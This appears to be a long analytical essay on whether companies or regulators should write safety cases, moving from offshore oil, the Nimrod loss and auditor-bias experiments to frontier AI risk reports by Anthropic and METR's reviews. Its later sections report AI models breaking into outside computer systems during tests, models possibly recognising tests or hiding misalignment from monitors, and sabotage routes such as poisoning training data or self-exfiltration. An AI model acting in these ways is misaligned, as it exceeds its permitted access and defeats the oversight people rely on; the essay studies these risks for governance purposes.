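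HSE has tried to spend less time on documents. Under the 1992 Regulations, a production platform might need 16 submissions over 25 years, and the 2005 Regulations cut that to about six. HSE said inspectors could then spend more time on site, which would help prevent a culture of "paper safety". The same phrase features prominently in an inquiry into a military safety case that went badly wrong.

### The Nimrod safety case

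On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan when fuel touched a hot surface shortly after the aircraft had refuelled in the air. All 14 people on board died. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate, and he published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

The Nimrod already had a safety case. According to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, which reproduces the review's summary, BAE Systems, a defence manufacturer, drew up the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's own Nimrod project team drew up the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The Ministry, which was responsible for the aircraft, owned the case.

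The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The review called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish". It was full of errors and missed the key dangers, despite warnings that included fuel leaks on Nimrods in the 1970s and 1980s. In November 2004, while the case was still being prepared, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which the review said should have been a wake-up call.

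BAE Systems had also left many hazards "open", meaning nobody had yet shown they were under control. A press report archived as News Sniffer's *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict* quotes the review's finding that the company "deliberately did not disclose to its customer the scale of the hazards". BAE gave the Ministry and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, a misleading impression of its assessment of the hot-air pipes. The Ministry so owned a safety case without understanding how much work remained, and QinetiQ did not correct the misunderstanding.

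BAE Systems was well placed to understand two of the design features that the review linked to the fire, because its predecessor, British Aerospace, had added them. But it did not fly or maintain the aircraft from day to day. *Zen and Safety Cases* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) lists faults in the military's safety cases, including "routine outsourcing to Industry" and "lack of vital operator input". The list also includes assuming from the start that the system was safe, ignoring its age, and treating the work as "archaeological", a matter of digging up old documents.

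The review proposed renaming safety cases "Risk Cases" and making them "home-grown", short, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents. Haddon-Cave wanted the case to be "an aid to thinking". An organisation that buys in the whole analysis misses much of that thinking, even if it signs the result. Haddon-Cave's view is close to Cullen's argument that a safety case should first assure the company itself.

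Nimrod does not prove that insiders write better safety cases. It is one disaster, and it had several causes besides distant authorship. An outside author that had been open about the unresolved hazards would have given the Ministry a chance to deal with them, and the Ministry's own team wrote the last phase and still missed the danger. But the disaster does show that a distant author can produce years of paperwork without finding the main hazard, and that an owner who doesn't understand the analysis is unlikely to notice the omission. Whoever drafts the text should therefore involve the people who run and maintain the system while the analysis is still under way.

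## How a commercial stake changes what the author writes

An author who worked with the Nimrod every day would probably have avoided some of the faults in its safety case, but the people who know a system best often work for a company that profits from running it. This stake can distort a safety case even if nobody lies. The author may sincerely read ambiguous evidence as reassuring, or stop looking for hazards once the argument seems complete. The author may also leave out bad results, or choose tests that an unsafe system has a fair chance of passing. These faults need different remedies, because requiring a company to publish every result does not fix a badly chosen test, and threatening punishment does little to correct an honest mistake.

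### Honest bias

The best-known critic of safety cases is Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor who studies the safety of engineered systems. In a set of slides, *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she says there is "always a way to argue that something is safe", even when it isn't. People look for evidence that supports their goal and interpret what they find in its favour, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Leveson expects engineers who set out to prove that a system is safe to concentrate on evidence of safety and build an argument from it. She wants regulators to stop certifying systems based on such arguments.

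This bias comes from the assignment, so it doesn't require a commercial stake. A civil servant who had to argue that a platform was safe could make the same mistake. But a company that earns money only if its platform is judged safe is likely to give its engineers that assignment.

Even defenders of safety cases take Leveson's concern about confirmation bias seriously. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) reject some objections as based on false premises, such as the idea that companies only ever write safety cases at the end of development, but they call the risk of confirmation bias credible. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that Leveson's criticisms echo Haddon-Cave's. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) says researchers have shown that writing a safety case free of the bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible.

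Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist, disagreed on a mailing list for safety engineers. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, he reported seeing no systematic bias among assessors of safety cases. He also knew companies that present the same case for the same equipment to civil aviation authorities and to safety case regulators. This is one person's experience, mostly of assessors, who have less reason than authors to want a particular answer.

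Leveson's wider attack on safety cases is weaker. She wrote in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil and gas, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, who worked for HSE's offshore division in the 1990s, replied in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that she gave no source for this claim and that the published North Sea data did not support it. But he agreed with her about confirmation bias, and wrote that it is why the British and Australian regimes put so much emphasis on rigorous challenge by the regulator.

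Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes a similar objection to safety cases for frontier AI in Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*. He thinks writing one would have "bad epistemic effects" on researchers, who would reason worse because their job would be to argue that a model is safe. He expects the damage to be greater because a company would probably proceed even if its researchers could not write a good case, and would want the document to make the company look as good as possible. He would prefer a risk report that gives the strongest arguments for and against danger, describes incidents and broken commitments, and identifies where the evidence is too weak to rule out a risk.

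Greenblatt considers the counterargument that a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas a risk report showing little evidence of danger could sound like permission to go ahead. He agrees that developers should bear the burden, but he expects them to respond by writing bad safety cases, and he doubts that outsiders could force strong action by pointing this out.

One reader of Greenblatt's article doubted that the document's name would matter much, since researchers reluctant to write about extreme dangers in a safety case would be just as reluctant in a risk report. Feakins and colleagues think his complaint applies to cases that developers write at the end to confirm a model is safe, not to the through-life cases they favour. Starting earlier would help, but the employees collecting the evidence would still work for a company that wants to release the model. Researchers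 could help test whether the type of document matters by giving two groups of engineers the same test results, asking one group for a safety case and the other for a risk report, and counting the dangers each group mentions.

### Experiments with auditors

Accounting provides more direct evidence of bias, because auditors also judge ambiguous evidence for clients who want a particular answer. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave five hypothetical cases to 139 auditors at one of the four largest US accounting firms. In each case, a company had chosen an accounting treatment that the rules did not clearly allow or forbid. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for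 those working for the investor.

The difference is modest, but the auditors had little reason to show any bias. No real company had hired them for these cases, so they had no fee to protect, and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". They had also recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a criminal conviction, and several worried that its fate would reflect badly on them.

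A second experiment tested whether people believe their own slanted judgements. The researchers put 112 paid volunteers into groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each side. All four read the same information about a company for sale. After advising their clients, the agents gave the researchers a private estimate of the company's value. They earned a bonus if they came close to $14 million, the value a panel of professors had set. The sellers' agents' estimates averaged $17.6 million, and the buyers' agents' averaged $9.8 million. Since the agents missed out on the bonus if they were wrong, they had probably come to believe figures that suited their clients.

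The agents knew their role had influenced them but underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by about $0.13 million, but their average estimate was $4.2 million below the professors' figure. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this kind of process "moral seduction", in which professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

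In the second experiment, some agents received a flat fee, others earned more if their client got a better price, and others could hope for further work from the client. Their private estimates did not differ significantly between these schemes, but with only 56 agents across three pay schemes and two roles, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay. A flat fee did not make the agents neutral. In a third experiment every agent received one, and the sellers' agents still gave higher estimates than the buyers' agents ($16.5 million against $11.3 million). A developer that paid its safety staff the same whether or not a model was released would probably still get biased safety cases if it asked them to argue for release.

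### Stopping the search

Bias also affects how long people keep looking for mistakes. Suppose engineers check a test whenever a system fails it, but never when the system passes. Each check is honest and may find a real mistake. Over time, though, the engineers will correct the mistakes that made the system look dangerous and miss the ones that made it look safe.

The same can happen when an author lists hazards. Once the list has ten hazards, each with a safeguard, the argument looks complete, and the author has little reason to spend another month looking for an eleventh that might delay approval. Greenblatt expects an emphasis on safety cases to make employees of AI developers less likely to look for evidence of risk. Writing also takes time away from looking for hazards. MIT Energy Initiative's *risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees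 write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and do little to make it safe.

Leveson and Thomas point out in Communications of the ACM (2023) that many companies validate a system only after they have designed and built it, when major changes are very expensive. Those companies then have a strong incentive to look for minor patches that they can argue are "safe enough", even if a more thorough solution exists.

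A search for hazards can also stop too early when nobody has a commercial stake. In a message to a mailing list, Leveson (2014) described a new air traffic control standard that agencies and experts on both sides of the Atlantic had written and many people had vetted. Her project easily found important cases missing from the supporting analysis. She also thought the analysts had invented their probabilities, particularly those about human behaviour. She blamed inadequate methods, which were based on the assumption that accidents happen only when components fail. Reviewers who share the author's methods are likely to miss the same hazards, even if they have no stake in the outcome.

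Telling analysts to look for danger may produce better results. Leveson's slides describe a "non-advocate risk assessment" of an American missile defence system, in which analysts searched for ways it could launch a missile by accident. They found so many that the military delayed testing and deployment for six months. In many of these scenarios, every component was working as intended. But Leveson credits a method of analysis that she developed herself, and this may have contributed more than the instruction to look for danger. She also does not compare the results with a safety case for the same system.

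### Leaving out bad results

An author who has looked hard can still report only the good news. Suppose an unsafe system has a 30% chance of passing any one test, and the results of different tests are independent. If the author runs one test and reports the result, the system gets a favourable report 30% of the time. If the author runs five tests and reports only the best result, the report is unfavourable only when the system fails all five. The chance of a favourable report is therefore

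1 − 0.7^5 = 0.83.

Every statement in a report that gives only the best of several test results may be true, but the reader learns very little from it. Suppose that 80% of systems are safe, that a safe system passes every test, and that an unsafe system has an independent 30% chance of passing each one. If the author ran only one test, a pass should make a reader about 93% confident that the system is safe. If the author ran five tests and reported only the best result, a pass justifies only about 83% confidence, barely above the initial 80%. If the author reported passes on all five tests, the reader could be more than 99.9% confident, because an unsafe system would pass all five only about once in 400 attempts.

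Real tests are rarely independent, because one weakness in the testers' methods can affect them all. This reduces both what an author gains by picking the best result and what a reader learns from a complete report.

In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that hiding bad results may no longer help a developer if readers expect it. In a simple example, every developer runs the same safety test, which gives a score from 1 to 10, and all scores are equally common. A developer may keep its score secret but can't falsify it. If readers assumed that a secret score was average, 5.5, every developer with a 6 or more would publish. The secret scores would then run from 1 to 5 and average 3, so sensible readers would lower their guess to 3, and developers with a 4 or 5 would publish too. This continues until every developer with a score above 1 has a reason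 to publish.

A safety case regime suits this approach because the author already bears the burden of proof, so a regulator can treat a missing result as a failure. In the earlier example, a company that reported one pass out of five would have four failures against it and could improve its position only by producing more passes. The regulator could also require companies to register each test before running it.

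The reply fails if readers don't know what evidence could exist. A regulator that has never heard of a test can't ask for the result. If it knows of the test but can't tell whether a company ran it, and accepts not having run it as an excuse, a company with a bad result can pretend it never ran the test. A developer may also have a good reason to withhold the details of a biological weapons test, because they would help a terrorist, but a regulator that accepts this reason gives other developers a way to hide bad results. The reply also fails if the regulator isn't willing to refuse a company that stays silent.

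### Choosing a lenient test

A company that chooses the test can shift a decision in its own favour even if it reports the results completely and honestly. *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, analyses how someone can do this by choosing how to investigate a question.

Their reasoning applies to safety testing. Suppose 800 of every 1,000 systems are safe, nobody can tell which without a test, and the regulator accepts a system only if it is at least 95% confident that the system is safe. Without a test, the regulator is only 80% confident in each system, so it accepts none. With a perfect test, it would accept only the 800 safe systems. The company can get more systems accepted by choosing a test that passes every safe system and 21% of the unsafe ones.

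| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe systems | 800 | 0 |
| Unsafe systems | 42 | 158 |

Of the 842 systems that pass, 800 are safe, which is 95%. The regulator therefore accepts 84.2% of all systems, including 42 unsafe ones that a perfect test would have caught. To find the figure of 21%, call the share of unsafe systems that pass *q* and set the regulator's confidence after a pass equal to its threshold:

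0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2*q*) = 0.95, so *q* ≈ 0.21.

If the test were any more lenient, a pass would leave the regulator less than 95% confident and it would accept nothing.

The regulator in this example knows how the test works, sees every result and draws the correct conclusion. But the company has chosen a test that gives the regulator no more confidence than it demands. A stricter threshold helps. If the regulator demanded 99% confidence, the company's best test would pass only about 8 of the 200 unsafe systems. A regulator that trusts the industry is in a worse position. With the original threshold, if it believed from the start that 95% of systems were safe, the company would do best to run no test.

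No company can adjust a test this precisely, but it can choose the more lenient of two reasonable tests. An AI developer, for instance, could give its testers two days instead of two months to draw out a model's dangerous abilities. Readers of the safety case might know about the time limit and still have no better test to rely on.

Leveson's alternative to safety cases partly addresses this problem. She favours the approach of MIL-STD-882, an American defence standard under which developers carry out set safety tasks, including hazard analysis, following a plan the customer approves. In the email discussion *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), she argued that a company following a required process does not select what to tell the regulator, so confirmation bias does not arise. She also said, from her own conversations, that some American companies wanted safety cases in the hope of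 avoiding rigorous hazard analysis. Wilkinson disputes this account of industry's motives, at least for the North Sea, where complying with the new regime was neither cheap nor easy.

Les Chambers, an engineer who had written a safety case for an underground railway in Asia, replied to Leveson that developers supply the evidence under any regime and can be selective about it. He added that good paperwork about a test or review often reveals little about how effective it was. Leveson probably claims too much for required processes, since a company can carry out a required hazard analysis without looking very hard. But a regulator that specifies the test and how thoroughly the company must run it takes away the company's choice between a strict test and a lenient one. For frontier AI, the regulator would first have to know which tests were good enough.

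### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Hiring an outsider doesn't remove the commercial stake if the company chooses and pays the outsider. The Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire outside auditors since 1996. The auditors visit each plant three times a year, measure its emissions and report to the state regulator. As safeguards, the scheme requires auditors to have scientific qualifications and be recertified every two years, bars audit firms from staying with the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allows the regulator to strike off auditors who report inaccurately.

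Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* that these safeguards had not kept the auditors honest. Plants that reported a payment had spent an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $510) on an audit. The researchers estimated that a thorough audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors had probably not taken all the required measurements.

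The researchers worked with the regulator on a randomised trial of a different arrangement, covering 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. Plants in the control group went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other 233 plants, the researchers made three changes together:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year. In the second year, the most accurate third of auditors earned 52,500 and the least accurate 35,000.
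- They sent technical staff from other institutions to repeat the measurements after a random 20% of visits.

The repeat measurements showed how the auditors' reports differed from what the plants emitted. In the control group, 73% of the auditors' readings for particulates, such as smoke and dust, were between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. Only 19% of the repeat measurements fell in this range, and the true levels were generally much higher. Under the new arrangement, 39% of the auditors' readings fell in this range, compared with 14% of the repeat measurements. Their reports were still too favourable, but much less so. The plants also reduced their pollution, probably because they now expected the regulator to see more accurate figures.

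A separate part of the trial roughly doubled the number of inspections, from two a year to four. The regulator cited these plants for more violations, but a preliminary analysis found no significant fall in their pollution. The researchers suggested that too many steps still separated an inspection from any penalty. About three in ten plants submitted no audit in a typical year, and the regulator left many of them unpunished. Grossman and Milgrom's argument doesn't work under a regulator like this, because a plant with bad readings can send nothing.

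The Gujarat auditors were formally independent companies, but they relied on the plants for their next contract, much as METR and other outside evaluators of AI rely on developers for access. The trial can't show which change helped most, because the researchers made all of them at once. Emissions are also easier to check than safety arguments. In Gujarat, a second team usually repeated the measurements within about a week, but no team could measure whether a model's chance of causing a catastrophe is below one in ten million.

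The trial does not necessarily contradict the laboratory result that pay made little difference, because agents on a flat fee in the laboratory still had a client to represent, whereas the Gujarat reform took away the plant's power to choose its auditor. Some of the Gujarat auditors were probably also dishonest rather than biased. An auditor who never takes a reading has no evidence to misinterpret, and can respond to better pay and the threat of a check by starting to take readings.

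### Liability and reputation

Some defenders of company authorship think companies already have enough reason to tell the truth. A company that conceals a hazard may face lawsuits, lose customers or destroy its own plant. Even Leveson and Thomas say that the threat of lawsuits forces companies to have an effective safety strategy, and that a highly publicised accident can put a company out of business.

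This argument is strongest when accidents are frequent and follow quickly, when courts can trace the harm to the company, and when the company can afford to pay for it. A carmaker that understated how often its brakes failed might face claims within months. Reputation also encourages honesty when a company deals repeatedly with someone who can check what it says. An operator with thirty platforms has good reason not to mislead HSE about one of them, because inspectors who found out would distrust its other twenty-nine safety cases.

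Occidental stood to lose its Piper Alpha platform in a disaster, but still rejected safeguards because its managers did not expect one. Liability gives a company a reason to avoid dangers it recognizes, but does little to correct a sincere belief that there is no danger. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman make this point about the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which increased US criminal penalties for accounting fraud. Auditors can't choose to stop a bias they don't notice. The penalties are also distant and uncertain, while the client is familiar and the consequences of displeasing it are immediate.

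A reputation for honesty brings an auditor business only if the paying customer wants honest reports. Many of the Gujarat auditors the regulator regarded most highly told the researchers that they had cut back or stopped their audit work because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit. They were known for honesty, but the plants preferred cheap, favourable reports.

Catastrophic risk weakens liability further because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a developer with assets of $100 billion wants to release a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer's expected loss is at most a thousandth of its assets, or $100 million. If releasing the model now would earn it $1 billion more than waiting to fix the problem, the developer gains by going ahead, even if it estimates the risk correctly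 and the courts work perfectly. Compulsory insurance would increase the developer's share of the cost, but no insurer could pay $10 trillion, and the worst disasters would leave nobody alive to sue.

Because disasters are rare, customers and investors also learn little from a developer's record about how careful it is. Suppose a careful developer runs a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year and a careless one runs a 1% risk. After ten years, the careful developer has a 99% chance of a clean record and the careless one has a 90% chance. The careless developer may also have released its models sooner and earned more money.

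Liability can discourage a company from looking for hazards, because anyone who later sues could use an internal document that describes a danger against it. Greenblatt worries that transparency could have a similar effect, and that a company could end up "burying its head in the sand" to avoid creating evidence it would have to share.

Penalties would work better if they depended on the accuracy of the report rather than on whether a disaster followed. The least accurate auditors in the Gujarat trial earned less in the second year whether or not the pollution had made anyone ill. A regulator could punish a developer for leaving a failed test out of its safety case before the omission caused an accident. The regulator would need staff who could recognise what was missing and access to the developer's records, or help from an outsider writing an opposing case. Such penalties would deter deliberate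 omission, but a company that sincerely believes its system is safe also needs someone else whose job is to look for evidence that it isn't.

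## Safety cases written by frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers now write documents that work much like safety cases, and outsiders have reviewed several of them. The evidence is narrow because most of it comes from one developer, Anthropic, and one reviewer, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. But it concerns real documents, whereas the experiments with auditors could only suggest how a commercial stake might affect such documents.

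### Why the developer became the author

When Buhl and colleagues made their proposal in 2024, 16 companies had promised to publish policies for managing catastrophic risk and four had done so. There were no settled methods for showing that a frontier model was safe, so Buhl and colleagues wanted the developer to choose suitable methods, which "capitalizes on developers' expertise and resources". They also expected that developers would find gaps in their own risk assessments by spelling out the argument, much as Wilkinson found in the offshore industry.

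This argument rests on expertise, whereas Cullen's was mainly about control. Expertise alone would justify hiring the developer's engineers to advise another author.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledged little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. They also reported the criticism that safety cases give false assurance because good ones are so hard to write or review. They thought nobody yet knew how to write an adequate case for models much more dangerous than those of 2024, so an appeal to the developer's expertise is weakest for those models.

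### What the law asks developers to write

California, New York and the European Union all require developers to write about their own risks, but none requires a regulator to accept what they write before release.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and according to TensorFeed's summary, its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of any assessments of risk from their internal use of models.

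SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty applies even if no disaster happens, so it can deter a developer from hiding a failed test. But the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so it does little about honest bias.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It imposes similar duties, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

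The European Union asks for something closer to a safety case. Developers that sign the safety chapter of its code of practice for general-purpose AI must give the EU's AI Office a "model report" on each of their most capable models. The report must explain why the model's systemic risks are acceptable and what would invalidate that justification. Signing is voluntary, but the underlying duties in the AI Act are binding, and the European Commission can fine a developer or restrict its model. The Commission uses these powers after the model is on the market, so a developer can release a model with a weak report and argue with the regulator later, which the operator of a British offshore platform cannot do.

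OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit both the Californian law and the European code. The framework applies to released models, and OpenAI says it also covers internal models "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Anthropic has a similar compliance document. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a complaint by Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies, that this document contains no binding provisions on internal use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the omission as necessary for flexibility. The dispute matters because outsiders know least about internal use.

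### What a developer knows about its own model

During its first review, METR asked Anthropic questions that only a developer could answer, since an outsider couldn't have found the answers by testing the finished model. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of the systems that monitor its models, how much more computation it had used than for earlier models, and whether training could have made a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to its behaviour. METR also asked about a "deceptive AI persona" that had appeared in early versions of a model, and whether any employee had blown the whistle on the report.

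Outsiders may not know that a model exists. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had an internal model it did not intend to release. Staff were already using it heavily to write software and generate training data, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). A safety case written only for public releases would not have covered that model.

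A developer knows much less about what its model will do than an engineer knows about a platform, where the engineer can measure the thickness of a pipe. Training produces the model's abilities and motives, and nobody writes them down, so the developer has to infer them from tests. The model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that training may simply have taught models to do well on the tests of good behaviour that companies report.

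Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has a serious hidden tendency to cause harm. The model then passes a test that harmless models always pass. If the test catches 90% of harmful models, the chance that this one is harmful falls to about 1%. If harmful models usually recognise the test and it catches only 20% of them, the chance is still about 8%. The developer knows how it ran the test, but it has to estimate the detection rate, and the conclusion depends on that estimate. It can deliberately train a harmful model to see whether the test catches it, but a model that became harmful by accident may be harder to catch.

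A developer can also overlook evidence in its own records. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed another set of transcripts in which models had internet access. Staff noticed the omission in August while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

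Anthropic had the evidence of the fourth incident for seven months, and staff found it because they were preparing to show their files to an outsider. Anthropic was still the only organisation that could have run the larger search.

Anthropic could also explain the incidents in more than one way. According to the list of complaints that Mowshowitz reproduces, the company told Congress in a letter that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and not as evidence that the models had misaligned goals. It later retreated from the letter, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled it better. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor operational security but also two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The letter's explanation was more convenient for a company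 that sells the models. The auditors that Moore and colleagues describe tended to read this kind of ambiguous evidence in their client's favour.

Cullen's argument about control applies well to AI, because only the developer can change the training, repair the monitoring or stop a model that its own staff are using. His assumption that the operator understands the hazard applies less well. A developer has better access than anyone else to the evidence about its model, but it may not have examined that evidence or be able to interpret it.

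### Anthropic's reports

Anthropic has published the longest series of self-written safety cases. The company chose the claims, wrote the reports and approved them itself. Outsiders reviewed parts of the reports but could not reject them.

The series began in October 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described the pilot as practice for obligations the company might later take on under its safety policy. They concluded that the company's models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of taking harmful actions of their own accord that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Two other employees wrote an internal review. Anthropic had already released the models, so their release did not depend on anyone accepting the report.

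The pilot's argument had two layers. Bowman and colleagues listed nine ways in which a model could prepare the ground for a catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of future models or copying itself out of the company's control. They then made three general claims about Claude Opus 4, the main model covered:

- It was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes of independent work.
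- It could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

In February 2026 Anthropic published a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and then the first full report in the series, *Risk Report* (2026). In that report's section on sabotage, Anthropic began with what it had expected before testing, based on earlier models, the incentives in training and the difficulty of making a model subtly misaligned even on purpose. It then argued that tests of the new model had found no dangerous and coherent goals. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment very low, and gave the same rating to the risk that Opus 4.6 or a less capable model would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field.

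Anthropic's August report, also titled *Risk Report* (2026), is 186 pages long and describes the situation as of 15 July. It raised the estimated misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios reported that the change was due to the recent cybersecurity incidents.

The argument had also changed. The pilot relied heavily on Opus 4 being bad at long tasks. The August report made eight claims, the first being that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to evade the company's tests and monitoring. Much of the rest depends on this claim, because finding no hidden misalignment is reassuring only if the model couldn't have hidden it. Anthropic listed as a limitation that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. Another claim was that the company would probably detect and stop many kinds of harmful behaviour in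 time. As models improve, then, the case depends less on what they can't do and more on how well the developer monitors them, which is harder for outsiders to check.

Anthropic also disclosed a serious failure in its protection against biological weapons. Its models run with classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous answers. Constantin (2026) recounts in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the classifiers did not work from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and converse with the models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic said that many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it worries about.

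The cause was a software setting meant for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody reviewing the logs could have noticed. Anthropic later used one of its models to review everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the others came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get dangerous answers.

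The February report therefore appeared while the classifiers were still off for contractors. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, points out that Anthropic has since revised its February verdict on chemical and biological weapons to a less favorable one. The February verdict could have been wrong without anyone being dishonest. The people assessing the safeguard apparently assumed it was running everywhere, much as Piper Alpha's management assumed the permit system was working.

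The disclosure still counts in favour of letting developers write their own safety cases. An outsider who tested the public version of the model would have found the classifiers working and had no reason to ask about a contractor platform. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists further admissions in the August document, including one instance of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources and another of training a model directly on misaligned behaviour. A company that wanted only to look good would have left these out. But the company chose when to disclose the gap, and did so at least three months after it closed.

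A worse rating also has no fixed consequence. Calvin further complains that the current version of Anthropic's safety policy drops the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it can't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended this change too as necessary flexibility.

### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed parts of all these reports. It agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion each time, but its opinion of the arguments varied.

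METR's review of the pilot was the most favourable. METR saw the full text, including passages Anthropic had removed from the public version, and thought the removals were justified. It found the evidence clearly presented and most of the reasoning sound. A draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues with the report. The final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant issues, partly because Anthropic had corrected the report in response to the draft.

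METR mainly disagreed with Anthropic over whether Opus 4 could hide its reasoning. Anthropic relied on the model needing to write out its thoughts to plan anything complicated. METR replied that a model might act on bad motives almost by instinct, with too little reasoning for anyone to notice, though it considered this unlikely in Opus 4. METR also criticised individual pieces of evidence. Anthropic had cited how easily users could trick the model as a sign of limited ability, but METR thought this was almost no evidence of how well the model handled complex tasks.

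In March 2026, METR reviewed the sabotage report on Opus 4.6. It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis. The model might have recognised that it was being tested, and METR knew of some mildly misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

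At that point, neither METR nor Anthropic knew that an early version of the same model had broken into a real system in January. The break-in happened in a test without the usual safeguards, so METR's statement about public use was still accurate. But a reviewer who is reassured by a lack of known incidents is relying on the developer to have found any that occurred.

METR made its harshest criticism in May, when it concluded that the February report's section on automated research and development did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied on a survey of its own staff about how they used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noted that earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the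 possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

One miscounted answer can't show whether the author was biased or careless, because even an unbiased author would make about half of such mistakes in the company's favour. The choice of evidence is more worrying, because Anthropic asked its own employees, who have a stake in the answer, and treated their replies as stronger evidence than they were. The verdict in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* stayed the same after Anthropic proposed changes to the text.

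METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. A poor argument for a correct conclusion is a more serious failing in a safety case than in scientific work, because the author of a safety case bears the burden of proof. A regulator applying the offshore rules would have had good reason to reject the section, even if the model was safe.

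The reviews of the August report show how much the terms of a review matter. In October, METR published its assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers called their assessment relatively lightweight because they had worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Mowshowitz summarised the result as METR questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low. A veto can still affect what people read, because the public might not hear about a review that the company had blocked.

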